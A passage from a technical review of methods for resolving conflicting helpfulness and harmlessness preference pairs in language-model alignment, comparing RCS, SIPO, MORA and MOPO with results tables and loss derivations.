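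If the learning rate explains only a small part of the difference, the data mattered more than the loss. Replacing DPO with SPO on the original UltraFeedback pairs raised the harmless rate from 56.53% to 62.69% and lowered helpfulness from 72.29% to 66.08%. Keeping DPO but switching to RCS pairs raised harmlessness far more and lowered helpfulness by only about one percentage point. SPO with RCS pairs reached 88.07% on harmlessness and 69.19% on helpfulness.

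The order of the stages made little difference. Training for helpfulness first and harmlessness second, with RCS in the second stage, gave 85.38% and 72.43%.

Xu and colleagues also reused the pairs sampled from Llama 3 to train a Mistral model. RCS again beat every alternative, with a harmless rate of 70.19% and a helpfulness win rate of 80.38%, compared with 50.96% and 74.16% for the original pairs. But the model was 85.76% harmless before the helpfulness stage, so its harmless rate still fell by more than 15 points, possibly because the sampled responses came from a different model.

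### Adding truthfulness

In a longer sequence, Xu and colleagues trained for harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness, which they measured with TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions. When they used the same method in both later stages, the UltraFeedback results were:

| Data for the later stages | Harmless rate (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) | TruthfulQA score (%) |
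|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 52.69 | 70.93 | 67.03 |
| Mixed | 70.76 | 67.82 | 63.11 |
| RSDPO-W | 80.57 | 71.92 | 63.87 |
| RCS | 86.34 | 75.52 | 67.04 |

RCS kept the harmless rate above 85% through two further stages. It also had the highest helpfulness, and its truthfulness was about the same as with the original pairs. On HelpSteer2, its harmless rate was 85.57% and its helpfulness was 74.03%. Its truthfulness was 66.34%, which was 0.16 points lower than with the original pairs.

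In another version, every method started the truthfulness stage from the same model, which had already trained on the original harmlessness and helpfulness pairs. RCS then had the highest helpfulness (76.14%) and truthfulness (68.07%) of the four methods, but its harmless rate was 62.11%. The starting model was presumably the one that scored 56.53% for harmlessness above. Training on agreeing pairs in the last stage therefore recovered little of the harmlessness lost in the helpfulness stage, and RCS appears to be much better at preventing such losses than at reversing them.

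A developer can also require agreement on only some objectives. In the truthfulness stage of this second version, leaving helpfulness out of the test raised the harmless rate to 72.30% and lowered the helpfulness win rate to 72.90%. Leaving out harmlessness gave a harmless rate of 55.19% and a helpfulness win rate of 77.90%. Truthfulness stayed near 68% throughout. The choice of which objectives to include matters more as their number grows, because full agreement becomes rare. *STAGE* reports that requiring agreement on all 15 of its objectives left fewer than 2,000 pairs from 20,000 prompts.

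### What the dominance rule contributes

RCS combines new samples, a dominance test and a preference for wide gaps. The earlier HelpSteer2 comparison of three ways to choose a pair helps separate their effects.

Replacing the original pairs with new samples, without the dominance test, raised helpfulness by about 9 points and left harmlessness almost unchanged. Adding the test raised harmlessness but removed most of the gain in helpfulness.

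RCS has the best average of the three, 73.50% against 69.78% without the dominance test and 70.88% with a random agreeing pair. However, the variant without the test is more helpful than RCS, and the one with a random agreeing pair is more harmless. The average weights helpfulness and harmlessness equally, but RCS comes first as long as helpfulness gets between about 25% and 68% of the weight. A developer who gives helpfulness more weight than that would do better without the dominance test.

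Excluding conflicting pairs isn't always worthwhile. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, which selects pairs differently, excluding conflicts lowered the average reward in all nine settings.

Preferring wide gaps may become a weakness if developers sample many more responses. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200 and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest, using one overall reward. Sampling more responses did not steadily improve the trained model and often made it worse. Using a rejected response about two standard deviations below the mean worked better than using the lowest-scoring one. In one Llama 3 model, pairing responses two standard deviations above and below the mean gave a win rate of 48.18%, about 3 points higher than the usual rule. Pairs with narrow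 gaps did much worse, at 34.63% in one case.

This supports RCS's choice of a wide gap over a random one, and the best and worst of only eight new samples are unlikely to be very extreme. But a developer with many objectives may need far more samples to find an agreeing pair, and the widest gap could then be the wrong choice. Xiao and colleagues suggest taking the rejected response from five random samples and the chosen response from the full set. Nobody has tried this together with a dominance test.

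### When the reward models are wrong

RCS relies on reward models to decide which pairs agree, and reward models make mistakes. Xu and colleagues argue, as they do for the filter, that small errors seldom change the order of the scores. They also argue that a wrongly ordered pair has a local effect and does little to the training as a whole.

The first reply is right about helpfulness in their main experiment, where RCS picks a pair with a helpfulness gap too wide for a small error to reverse. But the harmlessness gap can be arbitrarily small, and RCS searches up to 45 pairs for the passing pair with the widest helpfulness gap. Suppose one response has true helpfulness and harmlessness of (0.9, 0.45) and another has (0.3, 0.50), so the pair conflicts. If the reward model overstates the first response's harmlessness by 0.06, the pair passes, and its helpfulness gap of 0.6 will probably be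 wider than that of any correctly scored alternative. The search therefore tends to favour the most damaging errors, which let a helpful but more harmful response through.

The second reply is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' own filtering experiment. Training on the inconsistent helpfulness pairs made the model less safe on a separate set of harmful requests, so the pairs affected its responses to prompts other than their own.

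A modest share of wrong pairs may still be tolerable. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) reports that when fewer than 30% of labels are wrong, each further 10 percentage points of errors lowers performance by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase can lower it by 20 to 30 points. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that lopsided errors, such as those of an annotator who favours one model's answers, have the same effect on the expected loss as evenly spread errors at the same average rate. Their proof assumes that the chance of an error doesn't depend on what the responses contain, but searching for the widest gap makes that doubtful. Xu and colleagues don't report what share of the RCS pairs is in the wrong order.

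The default use of implicit rewards adds to the concern. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same six language models and on the same data. Explicit reward models have an extra output layer that produces the score. The implicit models depended more on superficial features of wording and were usually less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, although they did as well or better on mathematics and code. RCS scores newly worded answers to familiar prompts, which is closer to the paraphrase test.

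Xu and colleagues did test other reward models, including ArmoRM, an explicit one. The results on HelpSteer2 were:

| Reward model used for RCS | Harmless rate (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original pairs) | 71.24 | 60.24 |
| Implicit, trained on HelpSteer2 | 84.15 | 62.85 |
| Implicit, trained on UltraFeedback | 85.00 | 63.10 |
| ArmoRM, HelpSteer2 version | 86.65 | 63.47 |
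| ArmoRM, UltraFeedback version | 83.07 | 61.61 |

All four beat the original pairs on both measures, and they differ from one another by less than 4 points, so RCS evidently doesn't depend on one particular reward model. But all four were trained on standard preference data and are probably reasonably accurate, so the test doesn't show how much reward-model error RCS can withstand. Reversing a known share of the harmlessness comparisons before choosing the pairs, then measuring how far the harmless rate falls, would test this more directly.

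### Poor pairs, diversity and cost

Even accurate scores don't guarantee a good chosen response. A response that scores 0.2 on both objectives beats one that scores 0.1 on both, so RCS may train the model to imitate it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which applies to any method that ranks samples by reward gaps. They tested two remedies on a smaller Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which is more likely to write poor answers. RCS alone scored 80.76% for harmlessness and 61.98% for helpfulness. Requiring a reward gap above 0.2 raised these to 82.11% and 62.36%. Requiring the chosen response to score above 0.5, the only remedy of the two that sets a minimum standard for it, raised helpfulness to 62.61% but lowered harmlessness to 79.03%.

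Selecting for agreement could also leave a narrow set of similar texts. Xu and colleagues measured this with Self-BLEU, which rises as texts share more of their wording. It was 0.932 for the original data, 0.949 for RCS and 0.955 for RSDPO-W. Perplexity, which is lower for text that a language model predicts better, was 13.14, 13.83 and 13.80 respectively. RSDPO-W shows similar changes without a dominance test, so the changes probably come from using a model's own samples. Neither measure would detect a loss of variety in how the responses balance helpfulness against harmlessness.

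Xu and colleagues describe the extra computing as modest. For 10,000 prompts on eight H800 GPUs, sampling took 15 minutes and training took 40, for a total of 1.38 times the training time alone. The Mixed method doubles the training time, and a developer can reuse RCS pairs for other models. However, the 1.38 figure leaves out the reward models. The harmlessness model already exists after the first stage, but the default method also needs a model trained with DPO for helpfulness, just to supply scores. If that training also takes 40 minutes, the total rises to about 2.4 times basic training, unless the developer uses a ready-made reward model such as ArmoRM.

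## The case for writing a response that beats both originals

RCS can only choose among responses the model happens to sample, and its chosen response may still be less helpful than one of the originals. Li and colleagues instead want a dominating response for each conflicting pair A–B. Their method, Self-Improvement towards Pareto Optimality (SIPO), has the model revise its own drafts to produce one. They rule out filtering because conflicting pairs are too common to throw away, and hand-written replacements because they cost too much.

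### Drafting, reviewing and rewriting

SIPO begins like DPO soups, by training one DPO model per objective. On BeaverTails, these are a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model. On HelpSteer, the objectives are correctness and verbosity, where a longer, more detailed response counts as better. The main experiments use Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

Li and colleagues then generate new responses with MOD, which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each token. They use several weightings, so that some drafts lean towards helpfulness and others towards caution.

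Next, a model reviews each draft. On BeaverTails, its prompt contains two worked examples and an instruction to give three concise suggestions for making the response safer and more helpful. Different blends of the models wrote similar reviews, so Li and colleagues used the harmlessness model alone on BeaverTails and the correctness model alone on HelpSteer. The blend that wrote the draft then revises it using the review.

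In one HelpSteer example, the draft describes the puzzles in a Spanish children's magazine as a test of readers' knowledge and problem-solving skills. After a review asks for more detail, the rewritten version adds that the puzzles are often based on the magazine's content and are challenging and enjoyable. The new version is more verbose but adds almost no new information.

Rewriting can also make a draft worse. The paper's code repository, *SIPO*, therefore includes a step that keeps only rewrites that are no worse than the sampled responses. These rewrites and the unrevised drafts then go through the filter together.

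### The filter

A new response *y*\* passes if it beats both originals under every model *m* in a set *M*:

$$\hat r_m(x,y^*)>\hat r_m(x,y_A)\quad\text{and}\quad \hat r_m(x,y^*)>\hat r_m(x,y_B)\qquad\text{for every } m\in M$$

Here *r̂_m* is the implicit reward of model *m*. The set *M* contains the single-objective models and several merged models, made by taking weighted averages of the single-objective models' parameters, as in DPO soups. With six weightings from 0 to 1, a response must win 12 comparisons. If several responses to a prompt pass, SIPO picks the one with the highest average reward.

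Most of those comparisons probably add little. If a merged model's implicit reward were exactly the weighted sum of the two single-objective rewards, any response that scored higher on both would also score higher on the sum. Averaging parameters only approximates this sum, but that seems to be good enough. When Li and colleagues filtered with the two single-objective models alone, the average scores of the selected responses changed by about half a point or less, and they conclude that two models are generally sufficient.

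A response passed the filter for 2,102 of 2,500 conflicting BeaverTails pairs (84%) and for 369 of 582 HelpSteer pairs (63%). The higher rate for BeaverTails may be surprising, since being both more helpful and more harmless seems harder than being both more correct and longer. The original BeaverTails responses may have been poor and easy to beat, or the filter may have been too lenient.

The paper's formula for the implicit reward also leaves out the reference model. Taken literally, it scores a response by its log-probability alone, which favours short responses because log-probability falls with every extra token. But the responses that passed on HelpSteer scored higher on verbosity than the originals, so the experiment probably used the reference model and only the written formula omits it.

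### Retraining on the new pairs

Each new response gives two training pairs, *y*\* over A and *y*\* over B. Both single-objective models train on both pairs, with this loss for the model of objective *i*:

$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho_i(y^*)-\rho_i(y_l)\big]\Big)-\frac{\alpha}{|y^*|}\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x),\qquad \rho_i(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_i(y\mid x)$$

The rejected response *y_l* is A in one pair and B in the other. The reference *π_i* is a frozen copy of the same model after the first round of DPO, and |*y*\*| is the number of tokens in the new response. (The published version of the formula applies the likelihood term to the frozen model and gives it the wrong sign. The version here follows the description in the text.)

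The first term is the ordinary DPO loss, which can fall even while the new response becomes less probable. The second term counters this by rewarding the model for raising the probability of *y*\*. Its weight is small, since Li and colleagues set both α and β to 0.1. If the model gives the tokens of *y*\* a typical probability of one half, the second term adds about 0.07 to a DPO loss that starts at 0.69.

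The two models learned opposite preferences from A–B in the first round, but in the second they learn the same preferences from *y*\*–A and *y*\*–B. The second round makes only one pass over the data and uses a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than the first. The developer then combines the two retrained models with MOD or by averaging their parameters.

SIPO took 81 GPU hours on BeaverTails, including 64 for drafting and rewriting with MOD. Training MODPO for six weightings took 30 hours. SIPO's total falls to 29 hours if parameter averaging replaces MOD, so most of the extra time comes from MOD's slow generation.

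### What happens when a step is removed

Leaving out the rewriting stage lowered the Pareto front on both datasets, more so on HelpSteer. To test the filter, Li and colleagues replaced it with a random selection of the same number of rewritten responses. This lowered the front more than leaving out rewriting did. On HelpSteer, at some weightings, it gave worse results than plain MOD, which has no second round of training. The filter's choices are therefore informative, even though the rewards come from the models being trained.

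They also tried other pairings for the second round. In the list below, "preferred original" means A for the helpfulness model and B for the harmlessness model.

| Training pairs in the second round | Result |
|---|---|
| New over both originals (SIPO) | best overall |
| New over the preferred original only | about equal on BeaverTails, lower on HelpSteer |
| New over preferred, and preferred over the other original | lower on both |
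| Preferred over the other original, with no new response | worst on both, below MOD on HelpSteer |

The last row is a control for extra training. More DPO on the same conflicting pairs made results worse, so SIPO's gain didn't come just from training longer. The control is imperfect because repeating old pairs risks overfitting in a way that fresh text doesn't.

SIPO also failed to help when Li and colleagues applied it to pairs without a conflict, and it sometimes did worse than plain MOD. This is good evidence for their explanation, because if the benefit came only from training the models on their own revised text, it should have appeared on these pairs too. But there may have been less to repair, since both models had already learned the same preference from each agreeing pair.

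### Whether the new responses dominate

Li and colleagues checked the selected responses with reward models that had no part in the filtering. On HelpSteer, the new responses scored on average about 6% higher on correctness than the originals preferred for correctness, and about 27% higher on verbosity than the originals preferred for verbosity.

On BeaverTails, average harmlessness rose from −11.5 for the more harmless originals to −0.4 for the new responses, but average helpfulness fell from about 3.8 for the more helpful originals to 3.4. Average helpfulness couldn't have fallen if every new response had been more helpful than the original it was meant to beat. So at least some of the 2,102 new responses don't beat both originals on both objectives, as scored by the separate reward model, and the averages aren't enough to tell how many.

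The shortfall depends partly on how the drafts were sampled. When Li and colleagues sampled only at the two extreme weightings, average helpfulness dropped to 1.31. With a single weighting of 0.6, it was 3.89, slightly above the originals, and harmlessness was still well above −11.5. (The table's caption swaps the two objectives, but the table's value for the standard setting, 3.36, matches the 3.4 reported for helpfulness elsewhere.) A second full round of SIPO raised the helpfulness of the new responses to 6.3, well above the originals, so the method can overcome the first round's failure on helpfulness.

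### How the filter can pass a less helpful response

DPO teaches a model to rank A against B. It doesn't teach the model where a third response belongs. In the example below, training has lowered the probability of both originals and moved it to a vague reply that nobody rated. (Real responses have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.)

| Response | Reference model | Helpfulness model | Harmlessness model | Log ratio, helpfulness | Log ratio, harmlessness |
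|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.69 | −2.30 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.10 | −2.30 | −0.69 |
| Vague reply | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Both models rank A and B correctly, and each has a lower DPO loss than at the start. Yet the vague reply has the highest implicit reward under both, so it passes the filter as a dominating response.

This outcome is likely because SIPO scores text written by the same models that supply the rewards. For responses sampled from a model *π_i*, the average log ratio is

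$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_i}\big[\log\pi_i(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\ \ge\ 0$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference and is never negative. A model's own responses therefore have a log ratio of at least zero on average, regardless of their quality. DPO can push the log ratios of both responses in a dataset pair below zero. MOD draws on a blend of models, so the equation doesn't apply exactly to SIPO's drafts, but they still have a built-in advantage over text from elsewhere.

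Choosing the candidate with the highest average reward may add to the problem because it favours responses whose rewards are overestimated. Implicit rewards are also less reliable on unfamiliar wording, as Razin and colleagues found, and every rewritten response is newly worded.

It is unclear how serious this was in practice, because Li and colleagues don't report how often the filter and the separate reward models agreed on individual responses. The ablation suggests the filter is far better than a random choice, but the BeaverTails averages show that it makes mistakes. A developer could reduce those mistakes by filtering with reward models trained separately from the models that write the drafts.

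### Why training can still help

A response that narrowly fails to beat both originals on every objective may be nearly as useful as one that succeeds. For example, with the earlier helpfulness and harmlessness scores of A (4, 2) and B (2, 4), the model might write G (3.8, 6). G is better than B on both objectives but slightly less helpful than A, so G and A form a conflicting pair. A has the higher weighted sum only if helpfulness gets more than about 95% of the weight, so preferring G to A is the right label for almost every user.

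The BeaverTails averages are even more lopsided. The more helpful originals averaged −19.9 for harmlessness, and the new responses scored 19.5 points higher on harmlessness but only 0.4 points lower on helpfulness. If a point means the same on both scales, the more helpful original would have the higher weighted score only if helpfulness had a weight above 98%.

Training on *y*\* over B should also make the harmlessness model more helpful. In the first round, that model was trained to prefer B, the less helpful original. In the second, it is trained to prefer a response that is safer than B and usually more helpful. Consistent with this, the harmlessness model gained about 6 points of helpfulness, while the helpfulness model's helpfulness score barely changed. The wrong labels matter most for the helpfulness model, since it is meant for users who put all the weight on helpfulness.

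### Whether a dominating response always exists

SIPO found no response that passed for 16% of the BeaverTails pairs and 37% of the HelpSteer pairs. Sampling more responses might produce one that passes for some of these pairs. Using a stronger model might work for more of them, and Li and colleagues mention that option for future work.

Some prompts leave plenty of room to improve on both original responses. In one of the review examples, the question is which country has the worst-behaved children, and the response names the United States and blames lax parents. A new answer could plausibly avoid insulting a whole country and also give better advice about behaviour.

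Other prompts leave no room for a response that beats both originals. In the earlier methamphetamine example, the complete recipe is about as helpful as a response can be, and a plain refusal is about as harmless as one can be. A response that beat both would have to give better instructions than the recipe and be safer than the refusal, which no rewrite can do. SIPO's filter might still accept a response as better than both, because implicit rewards have no fixed maximum that would mark a refusal as already perfectly safe.

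Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that the prompt itself limits which combinations of rewards any response can reach, so sampling more responses to the same prompt cannot remove the conflict.

In one experiment, a Llama 3 model generated 16, 32 and 64 responses per prompt, using dangerous requests from SafeRLHF and ordinary ones from HelpSteer2. A language model rated helpfulness from 1 to 5, and Llama Guard judged safety. On the ordinary prompts, the share of responses rated 4 or 5 changed by less than 2% as the number of samples grew. On the dangerous prompts, the responses were mostly safe, but over 30% got the lowest helpfulness rating at every sample size.

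These shares are weak evidence that the prompt limits how good a response can be. If 30% of a model's responses deserve a 1, then roughly 30% will get a 1 whether one draws 16 responses or 64. More samples can still improve the best response found for each prompt, which is what matters for building pairs. Huang and colleagues write that this upper bound didn't rise either, but a stable distribution of ratings doesn't establish that. Even a stable upper bound could reflect the limits of the one model they sampled from. Testing whether the prompt or the model sets the limit would require a stronger model, or skilled people, to answer the same prompts.

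The rating instructions also partly determine the result. The judge must not lower a helpfulness score because the content is illegal or dangerous, and must give a 1 to a response that provides no useful information on the request. A bare refusal therefore has to score badly. A developer who counted a refusal with a good alternative as helpful would see a higher ceiling on the same prompts.

Huang and colleagues then trained models on pairs built from the samples. The chosen response was the safe sample with the highest reward, and the rejected response was normally the unsafe sample with the lowest. All figures are percentages from the same two tests that Xu and colleagues used.

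| Samples per prompt | Sequential: harmless | Sequential: helpful | Simultaneous: harmless | Simultaneous: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.81 | 39.56 | 99.52 | 54.41 |
| 32 | 97.88 | 34.40 | 99.61 | 53.04 |
| 64 | 97.50 | 46.39 | 99.42 | 54.33 |

Extra samples made no difference in simultaneous training. In sequential training, going from 16 to 64 samples raised helpfulness by nearly 7 points, but 32 samples did worse than either. All three sequential models scored below 50%, so they were less helpful than the original model.

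### Changing the prompt

If the prompt is the obstacle, a developer can change it, as Huang and colleagues do with Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation (MORA). MORA first finds dangerous prompts on which the model's responses average below 3.5 for helpfulness. A language model then merges each prompt with an unrelated ordinary request, producing four versions that read like real messages from a careless or upset user.

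In one example, the dangerous request is for help getting a legally parked car towed, and the ordinary one is about the thinking errors that cognitive behavioural therapy addresses. The merged prompt contains a complaint about the car and a question about how to have it towed illegally, followed by the question about therapy. A response can be both safe and useful by refusing the first part and answering the second.

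The model writes eight responses to each version. MORA discards any version whose eight responses are all safe or all unsafe, and from the rest it picks the version *v* with the widest gap:

$$v^*=\arg\max_{v}\Big[\max_{y\ \text{safe}} r(v,y)-\min_{y\ \text{unsafe}} r(v,y)\Big]$$

Here *r* is the score from a separate reward model with 27 billion parameters. The safe response with the highest score becomes the chosen one, and the unsafe response with the lowest score becomes the rejected one. If the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one, the pair has no conflict between safety and reward score.

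Huang and colleagues made 5,856 such pairs and used them in place of the ordinary safety data. With Llama 3 and UltraFeedback, the results were:

| Training | Harmless rate (%) | Helpfulness win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, harmlessness then helpfulness | 56.53 | 72.29 |
| MORA, harmlessness then helpfulness | 99.26 | 73.23 |
| DPO, helpfulness then harmlessness | 75.07 | 62.36 |
| MORA, helpfulness then harmlessness | 99.79 | 64.38 |

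MORA's helpfulness is only 1 to 2 points above that of DPO in either order, so nearly all the gain is in harmlessness. MORA also beats the 84.42% and 71.13% that Xu and colleagues reported for RCS. Huang and colleagues reuse sampled data from Xu and colleagues' work but leave RCS out of their comparisons. Several baseline figures are identical in the two papers, so comparing results across them is more reasonable than usual.

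With truthfulness added as a third training stage, MORA scored 99.71% for harmlessness, 76.64% for helpfulness and 72.53% for truthfulness. In simultaneous training, it scored 96.54% for harmlessness and 79.13% for helpfulness, compared with 94.03% and 70.06% for RSDPO-W, the baseline with the highest average. The larger gain was in helpfulness.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from merging prompts. The models trained on unmerged prompts in the sampling experiment also had harmless rates above 97%, so pairing safe responses with unsafe ones may be enough to produce rates that high. Their helpfulness was much lower, but they used HelpSteer2, whereas the simultaneous MORA run used UltraFeedback. The experiments lack a control run that keeps the same dangerous and ordinary requests as separate prompts and uses the same reward model and method of choosing pairs.

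Huang and colleagues also trained a model for helpfulness first, then for harmlessness on 10,000 SafeRLHF pairs plus a growing number of merged pairs. As they added up to 5,000 merged pairs, the harmless rate stayed above 97% and the helpfulness win rate rose to about 73%. The table shows only 64.38% for the same order of stages, perhaps because the merged pairs there replaced the ordinary safety data instead of supplementing it. But no run added the same number of ordinary pairs, so the improvement may come from the extra data rather than the merging.

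MORA teaches a model the useful skill of refusing a harmful request while still answering a harmless one in the same prompt. Asked to balance the equation for burning methane and also to explain how to make a bomb, the original model solved the equation and then started explaining how to make the bomb. The MORA model refused to explain the bomb and worked through the equation in detail.

The merged prompt has a good answer because it contains a harmless request that the model can fulfil, but this doesn't provide a dominating response for the original prompt. If someone asks only how to get a neighbour's car illegally towed, the model must still choose between answering and refusing, and the preference labels will conflict if the dataset scores helpfulness without regard to danger.

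Li and colleagues describe a less demanding alternative that could work when no response beats both originals, though they haven't tested it. The model would write one response more helpful than A and another more harmless than B, for example (5, 2) and (2, 5). These two responses would still conflict with each other, as A and B do, and Li and colleagues expect them to improve the front less than a dominating response would.

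## The case for keeping the conflicting pairs

The argument for keeping conflicting pairs is that only they show how the best response depends on the preference weights. In the earlier example, A (4, 2) beats C (3, 1) at every weighting, but whether A beats B (2, 4) depends on the weights. Filtering, RCS and SIPO all treat conflicting pairs as flaws in the data.

The case for keeping conflicting pairs is strongest for the best available responses to a prompt, those on the Pareto front. Any two of these with different scores conflict, because each beats the other on at least one objective. A dominance filter therefore removes every comparison between them. A model trained on the remaining pairs can learn to avoid poor responses, but it gets no direct evidence about which good response suits which weighting of the objectives.

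### What loss weighting does with a conflicting pair

On a conflicting pair, as mentioned earlier, the weighted gradients of the two losses cancel where σ(*z*) equals *w*, the weight of the objective that favours A. The derivation, which doesn't come from any of the papers, starts from the loss on the pair A–B:

$$\mathcal{L}_w(z)=-w\log\sigma(z)-(1-w)\log\sigma(-z)$$

The derivative of log σ(*z*) is 1 − σ(*z*), and the derivative of log σ(−*z*) is −σ(*z*), so

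$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_w}{dz}=-w\,[1-\sigma(z)]+(1-w)\,\sigma(z)=\sigma(z)-w$$

The slope is negative when σ(*z*) is below *w* and positive when it is above, so the loss has a single minimum:

$$\sigma(z^*)=w,\qquad z^*=\ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

| Weight *w* | Best *z* | Loss at the minimum | Change in the odds of A over B, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.39 | 0.50 | divided by 4 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 | none |
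| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.50 | multiplied by 4 |

The last column compares the trained model with the reference model. The effect is much larger at the smaller values of β that developers often use. At β = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 multiplies the odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million.

The gradients of the two losses pull in opposite directions, but their sizes change with *z*, and they cancel only when their weighted sizes are equal. At *w* = 0.8, the pull towards A is larger at *z* = 0 (0.40 against 0.10), the two are equal at *z* = 1.39 (0.16 each), and the pull towards B is larger at *z* = 3 (0.19 against 0.04). Li and colleagues describe the losses as negatives of each other, but if they were, the pair would never affect training at equal weights.

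At equal weights the pair has no effect on the first step, because training starts at *z* = 0. If updates on other prompts later raise *z* to 2, the slope becomes 0.38 and the pair pulls the odds back towards those of the reference model.

### Training without any conflicts

On an agreeing pair, both objectives favour the same response and the weights add up to one:

$$-w\log\sigma(z)-(1-w)\log\sigma(z)=-\log\sigma(z)$$

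If the objectives agree on every pair in the dataset, the loss is the same at every weighting. A developer who trains at six weightings then gets the same model six times, apart from random variation between runs, and the empirical Pareto front shrinks to a single point.

DPO soups have the same problem. With every conflict gone, the helpfulness and harmlessness runs use the same pairs with the same labels. The resulting models differ only by chance, so changing the proportions in which they are averaged has no systematic effect. MOD doesn't help either, because multiplying two identical probabilities, raised to *w* and 1 − *w*, gives the original probability.

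This result assumes that every pair has a label for every objective. If the helpfulness pairs and harmlessness pairs come from different prompts, the weights still determine how much each set counts, even when no pair conflicts. The result also assumes that the models haven't already learned from conflicts. SIPO's two models have, because they train on the original pairs before training on any dominating responses.

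MODPO escapes because its margins include the sizes of the score differences. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, its best *z* for a pair is, as before, the gap between the weighted sums. For pairs with the dominating response D (5, 5), this gives:

| Comparison | Helpfulness weight 0.2 | Helpfulness weight 0.5 | Helpfulness weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D over A | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| D over B | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
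| A over B, by subtraction | −1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The objectives agree on the pairs D–A and D–B, yet together these pairs imply the correct order of A and B at each weighting. The information about the trade-off now comes from the reward models, which had to be trained on data that included it.

In practice, this only partly avoids the problem. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that annotators sometimes prefer A to D, and those occasional reversals keep the best *z* finite. If a filter drops them, D wins every time and the loss keeps falling as *z* grows. The margins still make training differ between weightings, but the model no longer has the exact targets in the table.

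### A problem with a known front

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, tested agreeing pairs on a problem simple enough for the true front to be known. The prompt *x* and the response *y* are both numbers between 0 and 1, and two formulas supply the rewards. They used two versions:

| Version | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | *eˣ* + √*y* − *y* | −sin *x* − *y*² |
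| Set B | (*x* + *y*)² | log[(1 + *x*)/(1 + *y*)] |

In Set A, the first reward rises until *y* reaches 0.25 and then falls, while the second falls throughout. For any prompt, the responses from 0 to 0.25 make up the front and the rest are dominated. In Set B, the first reward rises with *y* throughout while the second falls, so every response is on the front and the two rewards rank every pair in opposite orders.

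One experiment used random pairs, each labelled separately by two rewards, with the labels sampled using the Bradley-Terry model. Of the four datasets built from these pairs, two each used the labels from one reward, a third kept only the pairs whose two labels agreed, and the fourth used labels sampled from a weighted sum of the rewards. Models trained with DPO on any of these datasets missed large parts of the Pareto front. A constrained method that maximised the first reward while keeping the second above a minimum came close to the front.

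Agnihotri and colleagues attribute the agreeing pairs' failure to losing every point with a meaningful trade-off. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rewards disagree about every pair in Set B, so an accurate filter would leave no data. The agreeing dataset exists only because sampled labels sometimes contradict the rewards.

A short calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows what such a dataset contains. Let Δ*r*₁ and Δ*r*₂ be the reward differences between *y* and *y*′. Both labels favour *y* with probability σ(Δ*r*₁)σ(Δ*r*₂), and both favour *y*′ with probability σ(−Δ*r*₁)σ(−Δ*r*₂). The ratio of the two is *e* raised to the power Δ*r*₁ + Δ*r*₂. The same steps work for conflicting labels, so

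$$P(\text{both favour }y\mid\text{labels agree})=\sigma(\Delta r_1+\Delta r_2)$$

$$P(\text{first favours }y\mid\text{labels conflict})=\sigma(\Delta r_1-\Delta r_2)$$

The agreeing pairs therefore look exactly like pairs labelled by the sum of the two rewards. In Set A, that sum is highest at a *y* of about 0.15, which is on the front. Agreeing pairs are a problem here because they lead to one particular compromise, even though that compromise is not a poor one.

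The conflicting pairs reveal the difference between the rewards, and any weighted sum needs both parts:

$$w\,r_1+(1-w)\,r_2=\tfrac12(r_1+r_2)+\left(w-\tfrac12\right)(r_1-r_2)$$

The agreeing pairs are enough at equal weights, where the second term vanishes, but at any other weighting they lack the part that conflicting pairs supply. This is probably the clearest case for keeping conflicts, although it depends on annotators judging each objective independently and following the Bradley-Terry model. A filter that uses reward-model scores, such as Xu and colleagues', doesn't produce such a simple sum, because it keeps pairs according to the order of their scores and not by chance.

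### Minimums instead of weights

Agnihotri and colleagues turned the constrained approach into a training method for language models, MOPO. They doubt that users can say what a weighting such as "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe" means. MOPO instead takes one objective as primary and sets a minimum for each of the others:

$$\max_\pi\; P_1(\pi)-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\qquad\text{subject to } P_2(\pi)\ge b$$

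*P*₁ is the probability that the model's response beats a comparison response on the primary objective, and *P*₂ is the same for the secondary objective. The constant τ penalises drift from the reference model, and *b* is the minimum.

MOPO gives each response *y* in the dataset an importance proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{p_1(y)+\lambda\,p_2(y)}{\tau}\right)$$

where *p*₁(*y*) and *p*₂(*y*) are its chances of winning on each objective. The multiplier λ rises when the secondary objective is below its minimum and falls when there is room to spare. The model then learns to imitate responses in proportion to their importance. If A and B are the only responses, A wins on the primary objective and B on the secondary, so the ratio of their importances is exp[(1 − λ)/τ]. A comes out ahead when λ is below 1 and B when it is above. The conflicting pair again has a finite target that depends on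 the trade-off.

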